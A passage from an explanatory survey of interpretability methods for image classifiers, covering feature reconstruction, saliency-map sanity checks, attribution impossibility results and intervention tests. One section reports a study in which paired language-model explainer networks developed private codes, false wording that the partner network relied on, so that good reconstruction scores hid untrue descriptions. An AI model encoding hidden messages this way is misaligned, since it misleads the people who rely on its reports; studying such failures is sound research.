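A single reconstruction per photograph is still useful for comparing encoders if the decoder's design and training data stay the same. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* makes this comparison between SigLIP and SigLIP2, which have the same architecture. SigLIP was trained only to match pictures with texts, while SigLIP2 was also trained to write captions and fill in hidden parts of pictures, among other tasks. For each encoder, a decoder was trained on 115,000 photographs to minimize pixel error. The reconstructions from SigLIP2 were closer to the originals at all four resolutions tested, whether similarity was measured with CLIP or SigLIP2 (p < 0.01 in each case).

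Higher resolution helped too, even though at every size these encoders output exactly one number per colour value in the picture. Such a ranking measures how much a decoder can recover, not how much the encoder has learned. Schneider and Vlachos recovered pictures more accurately from an untrained classifier than from a trained one, but the 2025 comparison includes no untrained encoder.

The same work edits features in a way that allows a check. Its authors swapped red and blue in 1,024 photographs and looked for a matrix $Q$ that turns the features of each original cell into those of the swapped one. They required $Q$ to preserve lengths and to undo itself when applied twice. For an encoder that simply stored the red and blue values of each cell, the solution would be

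$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix leaves a cell with equal red and blue unchanged and reverses the sign of any difference between them. A matrix of this kind also worked on the real features, which have 768 numbers per cell. The researchers tested it on new photographs by decoding one image from the edited features and another from the features of a photograph whose colours they had actually swapped. The two images were nearly identical. FeatInv-Viz has no such comparison, because nobody can photograph the same scene with a concept at a quarter of its strength.

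A similar matrix added colour to the features of greyscale photographs. It was accurate for skin, grass, trees and sky, whose colours vary little. The researchers note that its limits depend on how consistent an object's colours are in the real world. For example, the matrix gives a car one colour even if the real car could have been red or blue. A sampling decoder could show several possible colours.

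*Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders*, a paper for the 2026 WACV computer vision conference, appears to be the published form of this work under a new title. Its abstract describes the same reconstruction method, encoder families and colour edits. It adds experiments with models that interpret both pictures and text, which confirmed that the edits change the colours of objects in the reconstructions.

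### Many representations for one image

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, ask how many representations lead back to the same image, rather than how many images share one representation, as in the work discussed so far. They added random noise to the features of 64 ImageNet photographs and then, much as Mahendran and Vedaldi did, searched for an image whose features matched the noisy ones. In the lower layers of VGG-19, they recovered the photograph almost perfectly even when the correlation between the original and noisy features was only 0.3 (a correlation distance of 0.7). Results were similar for the lower layers of CLIP and the lower and middle layers of DINOv2, both vision transformers.

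This is possible because many features repeat the same information. Suppose that 10,000 features all store one brightness value of 1, half of them with the sign reversed. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 3.2 to each feature reduces the correlation with the original features to about 0.3. But restoring the signs and averaging all 10,000 features recovers the brightness with an error of about 3.2 / √10,000 ≈ 0.03.

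The finding somewhat weakens the objection to FeatInv's low cosine similarities, since features can be far apart and still lead back to the same picture, but it doesn't remove the objection. FeatInv operates on the deepest layers, and Onoo and colleagues found the effect mainly in earlier ones. They also used random noise, which cancels out in an average, unlike the systematic differences between the features of two different pictures of a cat.

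Onoo and colleagues define a picture's representation size as the largest distance at which they can still recover the picture. In VGG-19, it was larger for photographs the classifier labelled correctly than for photographs whose true label was not in its top five, especially in later layers. They suggest that the measure could help diagnose individual predictions. However, the comparison covers only eight photographs of each kind, and the misclassified ones may simply be more cluttered and harder to reconstruct. Pictures of pure noise had a representation size of zero in every layer. This could also mean that the search failed on them, because its optional regularizer favours natural-looking images.

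They also define misrepresentation. Let $\pi$ be a readout, any procedure that extracts information from features $h$. The features misrepresent the input if $\pi(h)$ differs from the truth, as when a person sees a rope and reports a snake. To exclude trivial readouts, they require $\pi$ to give the right answer for at least two different inputs. For the neon sign, the Perception Visualization decoder is the readout, and the features misrepresent the sign because the decoded image shows a television. Whether features misrepresent an input therefore depends on the decoder as well as the features. If another decoder drew a neon sign from the same features, the features would represent the sign correctly under that readout. The label "television" came from a different readout, the classifier's own head.

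## 2018 to 2026: testing whether a network uses what can be decoded

A decoder and a classifier's head can extract different information from the same features, so researchers have to change the network or the photograph to find out whether the classifier uses what the decoder shows. The crudest test is to destroy what the network has learned and check whether the explanation changes.

### Scrambling the weights

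Adebayo and colleagues proposed two such tests for saliency maps. The first scrambles the network's weights, either cumulatively or in one layer at a time. Cohen and colleagues later scrambled weights to test latent shift. The second trains a new network on the same pictures with shuffled labels, which it can only memorize. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, this network learned more than 95 per cent of the training labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. A map that stays much the same in either test can't help debug the trained network.

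They ran the tests on Inception v3 with ImageNet photographs and on smaller networks with handwritten digits and clothing. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, gave almost the same maps no matter how much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, did too. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, produced very similar pictures.

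The result for integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph and multiplies the total by the difference between the two, was mixed. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the class, changed almost at once. The outline remained because of the multiplication. Similarly, if an image shows a digit on a background of zeros, multiplying its pixels by random numbers still leaves the digit's shape.

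Grad-CAM passed, but that result depends on how the maps are compared. When Adebayo and colleagues compared maps on Inception v3 by structural similarity (SSIM), Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as maps from the two methods that failed.

### Disputes about the test

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the choice of pictures had influenced the results. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct map has to mark the digit, and a random network's map may well mark it too. They designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from an untrained network's map. In one, they placed photographs from two groups of categories side by side, and a ResNet-18 had to name only the object from the first group. For an espresso next to a baboon, guided backpropagation marked only the espresso with the trained network, but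 both photographs with a random one.

Guided backpropagation therefore does depend somewhat on the model. For an ordinary photograph of a single object, though, a viewer still can't tell from the method's map whether the network has learned anything, so the 2018 warning holds for that common case. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that passing the test is too weak a requirement to separate good methods from bad ones.

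*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports a narrower version of the original finding. In its experiments, every method that backpropagates gradients without modifying them, including integrated gradients, produced different maps when the network's weights were randomized.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined what makes a saliency map score well in the randomization test. They compared that test with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in which they blurred the 30 regions that a map scored highest and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient in the occlusion test, but worse in the randomization test.

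They give two reasons for the conflict, the first of which is noise. SSIM depends on the covariance of the two maps, which is about zero for unrelated noise, so a saliency method that returned new random dots every time would get a nearly perfect score.

The second is that randomizing some layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. In a ResNet-34, a skip connection carries the features around each block of layers, so when Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the originals. An accurate map should hardly change in that case. Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. If one of two equally large groups of activations is ten times as strong as the other and raises a neuron's total, then by their formula the weak group has only about a 3 per cent chance of raising it more. Binder and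 colleagues accept the test as a check on whether an explanation responds to the weights at all, but reject it as a way to rank methods that pass.

### Random weights behind a decoder

Suppose someone applies the test to the neon sign that appeared as a television in Perception Visualization. Scrambling only the head would make the label random but leave the reconstruction unchanged, because the decoder takes its input from the layer before the head. Only the saliency map in the blend could change.

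Scrambling the encoder requires a new decoder, because the old one was not trained on the features it now produces. The new decoder should be trained on the same photographs with the same loss. Untrained features can preserve a picture well, so a clear reconstruction would not be surprising. But if the television appears again, a decoder can produce it without anything the classifier has learned, so the television is not evidence about the classifier's mistake.

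If the television disappears when random features are used, the trained features may encode something specific to televisions. But they may instead have lost the details that distinguish a neon sign from a screen, and the decoder may have supplied the missing details from its training photographs. It would not need to do this with random features that kept those details. Retraining the classifier without the television category would help separate the two explanations, since a television that still appeared would probably come from the decoder.

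Decoders also add variation, because two decoders trained from different random starting weights will produce slightly different images from the same features. The change after scrambling is meaningful only if it is larger than that difference.

### Different behaviour, same attribution

Randomization shows whether a map depends on the network, but not whether a reader can infer from the map what the network would do if the photograph changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large group of methods, the map may provide no information about how the network would respond to such a change.

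The group consists of methods with two properties. A method is complete if its values for all features of an input $x$ add up to the difference between the model's output for $x$ and its average output over a set of baseline inputs, such as a blank image:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $\Phi_j$ is the value assigned to feature $j$, and $\mu$ is the distribution of baselines. A method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over all orders of adding the features.

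The problem appears even in a model with one feature, such as the brightness of a watermark on an X-ray, which is 1 in this image and 0 in the baseline. By completeness, the attribution must equal the model's score at brightness 1 minus its score at brightness 0. In the table, each model's score changes at a constant rate between the brightness levels shown.

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 1 | Attribution | Effect of dimming the watermark slightly |
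|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Score falls |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Score rises |

Models A and B get the same attribution even though only B responds to a small change. Model C gets an attribution of zero, although it responds more strongly than B.

The theorem generalizes this. Suppose that a user must decide from the attribution alone which of two behaviours a model shows near $x$, for instance whether it responds to a feature or ignores it. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models that ignore the feature, and sensitivity the lowest among all that respond. Then

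$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

A coin toss reaches 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 without looking at the model at all.

The result holds only if some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that interest the user, as black pixels usually do. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Networks with ReLUs generally meet this second condition, but purely linear models don't, and most methods give the right answer for linear models. The result also covers the worst case over all such models, and training might produce mostly well-behaved ones. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM's ReLU discards negative values and the map no longer adds up to a fixed quantity, so how well Grad-CAM does remains an open question.

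The theorem is about small changes near the original image. In the one-feature example, removing the watermark altogether changes the score by exactly the attribution. This doesn't always hold when features interact. Suppose an X-ray has two watermarks, and the score is 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. SHAP assigns 0.5 to each, but removing only one leaves the score at 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues applied the theorem to spurious features, which are properties, such as a watermark, that a model should ignore but may use. They also ran experiments on eight datasets, with ten networks per dataset and 20 examples per network. On images, integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as random guessing at identifying which pixels the output was sensitive to. So did the plain gradient and LIME, which the theorem does not cover. But testing single pixels is harsh, because a watermark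 covers many pixels and a map could mark the right patch while ranking the pixels inside it badly.

They advise skipping the attribution and running the model repeatedly with the feature altered. That works when the user already suspects the watermark. If the cue is unknown, someone has to notice it before anyone can alter it, and a saliency map or decoded image would have to draw attention to it. The survey by Giulivi and colleagues did not measure whether either does so, because participants only had to name the predicted label.

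### Directions that leave every score unchanged

For a decoder, the gap between what features retain and what the classifier uses has an exact size. Take the classifier behind Perception Visualization, a ResNet-50 adapted to 20 classes, and assume that its head averages the last feature map over the grid and passes the result to a single linear layer. Let $z_p$ be the 2,048 numbers in cell $p$ of the 7 by 7 grid, $W$ the layer's table of 20 × 2,048 weights and $b$ its 20 fixed offsets. The scores are

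$$s=W\Big(\frac{1}{49}\sum_{p=1}^{49}z_p\Big)+b$$

Each of the 20 scores is a weighted sum of the 100,352 numbers in the grid, so together the scores depend on at most 20 linear combinations of those numbers, while a decoder receives all 100,352 numbers.

Now add a change $d_p$ to each cell. The scores change by

$$\Delta s=\frac{1}{49}\,W\sum_{p=1}^{49}d_p$$

which is zero whenever $W\sum_p d_p=0$. One way to satisfy this is to let the changes in each channel cancel out across the grid, for instance by moving some "fur" from one cell to another. With 49 cells, each channel has 48 independent changes of this kind, which makes 48 × 2,048 = 98,304 in all. The other way is to change every cell by the same list $c$ of 2,048 numbers, chosen so that $Wc=0$. Twenty equations in 2,048 unknowns leave at least 2,028 independent solutions. The total is at least 100,332 directions, or 100,352 minus 20.

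The second kind of change can involve channels that matter to every class. Suppose a network has three channels, for fur, weave and carpet, with weights of 2, −1 and 1 for "cat" and −1, 2 and 1 for "laundry basket". Adding 1 to both fur and weave and subtracting 1 from carpet changes the "cat" score by 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 and the "laundry basket" score by −1 + 2 − 1 = 0. The decoded image could still change to show a furrier cat in a coarser basket on a barer floor, even though both scores stayed the same.

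The features can move only so far in these directions. A ReLU has set many of the numbers in the grid to zero, and those can only increase. But even if a photograph left only 20,000 numbers above zero, small changes to those numbers alone would still have at least 19,980 free directions. The features are also limited because not every point in the latent space corresponds to a photograph.

The count doesn't divide an image's visible properties into used and unused ones, either. Making a cat's ears rounder will usually move the features partly along the directions that matter to the score and partly along others, and the score responds to any movement along the directions that matter, however small. A change in a random direction would have on average 20/100,352, or 0.02 per cent, of its squared length along those directions. Changes in real photographs aren't random, so this figure doesn't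 apply to them.

Grad-CAM has a similar weakness at this layer. If activations move from one cell to another, the bright spot on the map moves with them, but the score stays the same.

For an earlier layer, the rest of the network isn't linear, so there is no fixed set of directions in which the layer's values can change without affecting the scores. For very small changes, though, the network is approximately linear, and the 20 scores again depend on at most 20 combinations of those values.

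### Blurring a region and suppressing a feature

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) intervened on both the photograph and the features. He trained a ConvNeXt network to recognize 70 families of aircraft with 92.2 per cent accuracy, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the features in the 7 by 7 grid just before the averaging step. The autoencoder converts the 768 numbers in each cell into a list of 8,192 numbers, called sparse features, with a penalty that keeps most of them close to zero. Its reconstructions retained 99.8 per cent of the variance in the original numbers.

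Sharma looked at the image patches that activated each sparse feature most and chose eight features with a recognizable theme, such as landing gear, cabin windows or the struts between a biplane's wings. For each feature, he took the 50 most strongly activating patches and either blurred them in the photograph or set the feature to zero inside the network. The table gives the averages over the eight features.

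| Intervention | Fall in the correct class's score | Predictions changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the selected patch | 0.478 | 1.5 |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.5 |
| Blur 3 × 3 patches around the selected one | 4.503 | 22.0 |
| Blur 3 × 3 patches elsewhere | 1.074 | 4.5 |
| Set the sparse feature to zero in one cell | 0.007 | 0 |
| Set the sparse feature to zero in all 49 cells | 0.098 | 0 |

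The last two rows compare the score with its value after the autoencoder encoded and decoded the features without any change. This keeps the autoencoder's own errors out of the result, as a reference autoencoder does for images.

The regions matter more than the single features that point to them. Sharma attributes this to the classifier spreading its evidence over many features and places. The interventions also differ greatly in size. Blurring nine patches affects everything the network computes for almost a fifth of the picture, while zeroing one sparse feature removes one entry out of 8,192, and other entries may hold much the same information. The averaging step also reduces the effect of a change in one cell. Removing the feature everywhere had about 14 times the effect of removing it at its strongest point.

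The controls are weaker than they seem. A random patch may show sky, so part of the gap between 22.0 and 4.5 per cent could come from blurring the background instead of the aircraft. A better control would blur another part of the same aircraft. A sparse feature picked at random is probably already inactive, in which case setting it to zero changes nothing.

The results for individual features show that a feature's appearance poorly predicts how much the classifier uses it. For one landing gear feature, blurring the nine patches changed only 4 per cent of predictions, even though all 50 of its strongest patches came from Boeing 737s, which suggests that it identifies that aircraft. Blurring changed 54 per cent of predictions for a feature that responded mostly to the fairings under the wing, although its most common aircraft made up only 36 per cent of its patches. The eight features were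 chosen by hand in one classifier, so the averages may not hold for other features or classifiers.

### Searching for plans in hidden states

Researchers have also used decoders to look for planning, which means considering possible future states before acting. A network might represent a future position in the same format as the current one, and a decoder trained on the current position could then draw both.

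One test of the idea uses Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules determine which cells of a grid live or die at each step. A network learned to predict how many cells would be alive after several steps. A decoder learned to reconstruct the starting grid from the encoder's output, with an adversarial term that pushed it towards realistic grids. When the decoder was applied to the network's later hidden states, it produced grids that correlated strongly with the true intermediate grids, although it had never been trained to produce them. Since a grid can resemble its predecessor, a useful baseline would be how strongly the starting grid itself correlates with the intermediate ones.

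The same approach failed on an AlphaZero-style chess network. The decoded boards often resembled the current position with pieces added or removed apparently at random. Some showed legal queen moves, but not consistently. The network may not search through future positions, or it may represent them in a more abstract form that this decoder can't reconstruct, so the failure is not evidence that planning is absent.

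The success with the Game of Life is not evidence that the network uses the decoded information, either. Such evidence would require an intervention. A researcher could alter a hidden state so that the decoder draws one extra living cell, work out from the rules how this should change the final count, and check whether the network's answer changes accordingly.

### Weak correlations in brain scans

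A property can also be recoverable from features to a statistically significant degree, but too weakly to matter. Gorriz, Segovia and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Projections and Atlases, a Cautionary Tale in Deep Neuroimaging*, trained an autoencoder on 818 brain scans from a study of Alzheimer's disease and correlated its latent representations with the amount of grey matter in 116 regions. They point out that with 300 scans, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough for statistical significance but explains only 1.2 per cent of the variance. Testing 116 regions at the 5 per cent level would also produce about six significant results by chance if there were no real correlations.

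Gorriz and colleagues' results depended heavily on how they reduced the latent representation to a few dimensions. They were looking for regions whose link with the representation separated healthy people from those with mild cognitive impairment. They found none when they used principal component analysis, which ignores the diagnoses, but all 116 when they used partial least squares, which uses the diagnoses to choose the dimensions. They attribute the second result to overfitting.

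The study contains no intervention, and its autoencoder makes no diagnosis, so it can't show that a network uses any region. Its warning applies to decoders because a faint trace in a reconstruction may reflect a correlation of this size. Reporting the share of variance a decoder recovers, as Spiridonov and colleagues did for single layers, is more informative than reporting only whether something can be decoded.

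### A good reconstruction with false details

A similar problem has appeared in language models. A natural-language autoencoder has one network that describes a model's internal numbers in words and another that tries to restore the numbers from the description. If the restored numbers are close to the originals, users tend to trust the description. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested this for a published pair of networks that describes Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model. The restored numbers scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

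Dingeto then changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and measured whether the restoration got worse. It got noticeably worse for only about 2 per cent of 1,517 claims. That figure is a lower bound, because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control where a topic was known to be present, the test detected it only 28 per cent of the time. Even so, the high score evidently came from the general gist of the descriptions, since it remained high after paraphrasing but fell sharply when the content words were hidden.

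In a second experiment, Dingeto used artificial stories whose facts were known exactly. In all five standard training runs, the two networks developed private codes, false wording that the second network had learned to rely on. When a separately trained network did the restoration instead, reliance on the coded claims fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent, while reliance on true claims persisted.

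Running a classifier on a decoded image can miss invented details in the same way. The classifier can still return the label "laundry basket" even if the colour of the wicker or the shape of a handle is invented. Dingeto's test can be applied directly here, by repainting a single detail of the reconstruction, running the encoder again, and checking whether the features move further from those of the photograph. If they don't, the features don't support that detail. The private codes correspond to the patterns that an autoencoder tuned on a classifier's gradients may add to a picture, so a second classifier is a useful check for such an autoencoder.

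Dingeto's remedy is to train the language model itself so that simple linear readers can extract chosen facts from its internal numbers. On the artificial stories, newly trained readers then recovered these facts perfectly, and the model's predictions were almost as good as before. But this training rewards the model for keeping the facts readable whether or not they help it predict, and Dingeto states that he did not test what the model does with them later. Training an image classifier this way would make its decoded images more reliable, but a developer would still have to test which of their contents affect the label.

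### Four checks for one saliency map

The procedure below combines the tests described so far and applies them to a single saliency map. It is not a published protocol, and its scores are invented.

Suppose a classifier gives a chest X-ray a 0.90 probability of pneumonia. The saliency map is brightest in a lower corner, where the hospital has printed a watermark. An image decoded from the classifier's last convolutional features shows pale letters in that corner.

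1. Decode the same X-ray with a reference autoencoder of the same architecture. This shows whether a network of this design can preserve the letters at all.
2. Replace the encoder's weights with random ones, train a new decoder, and decode the X-ray again. Recompute the saliency map with the random weights as well.
3. Paint over the watermark with texture from its surroundings and run the original classifier. The score falls to 0.35. Decode the edited X-ray too, because the letters should now be gone. If the decoder still draws them, it is inferring them from something else in the image, as the shoe decoder inferred darkness from height.
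4. Restore the watermark, paint over an equal area elsewhere in the same way, and run the classifier again. The score is 0.88.

Removing the watermark lowers the score by 0.55, while removing the control area lowers it by 0.02. A single control area gives little information about normal variation, so it is better to use several. If removing the watermark has a larger effect than removing any of 20 control areas, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent, assuming the watermark's location is otherwise no different from theirs. Some control areas should have edges and text-like contrast, since painting over an empty background changes almost nothing.

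The two removals determine what one can conclude about use.

| Score without the watermark | Score for the control | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.88 | The score depends on the watermark, and the map marked a place that matters |
| 0.35 | 0.37 | The classifier may be reacting to the painting itself, so the test is inconclusive |
| 0.89 | 0.88 | Removing the watermark alone has no effect, and the map is probably misleading here |
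| 0.89 | 0.35 | The map missed an area that matters more |

In the third case, the classifier could still be using the watermark if another cue, such as a second mark, is enough to keep the score high. Removing both at once would show this.

The decoded images determine what one can conclude about the features.

| Letters from the classifier's features | Letters from the reference | Letters from random weights | Implication |
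|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The trained features make the letters recoverable, provided that they vanish from the edited X-ray |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The letters are recoverable without training, so the picture is no evidence of what the classifier learned |
| No | Yes | Yes or no | The classifier discarded the letters, or its decoder failed to find them |
| No | No | No | The architecture or the decoder can't reproduce such small letters, so their absence means nothing |

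If the reference fails while the classifier's decoder draws the letters, the first suspicion should be that the decoder invented them.

The removal test takes precedence where the two tables seem to disagree. If the scores are 0.90, 0.35 and 0.88, the classifier depends on the watermark even if no decoder draws any letters. In that case the decoder has missed something the classifier uses, much as the 2014 search missed colours that AlexNet's features retained. If the decoded letters are clear but the score stays at 0.89 when the watermark is removed, the features retain the watermark, but there is no sign that this prediction uses it.

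The scores alone don't establish whether the classifier is responding to this hospital's name or to any bright text in a corner. Replacing the letters with others of the same size and brightness would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the score stays near 0.90, the wording is irrelevant, and if it falls to about 0.35, the classifier has learned this particular mark. Another test is to paste the watermark onto X-rays of healthy lungs from other hospitals. If it raises their pneumonia scores more than a meaningless mark of the same size does, the effect isn't specific to the first X-ray.
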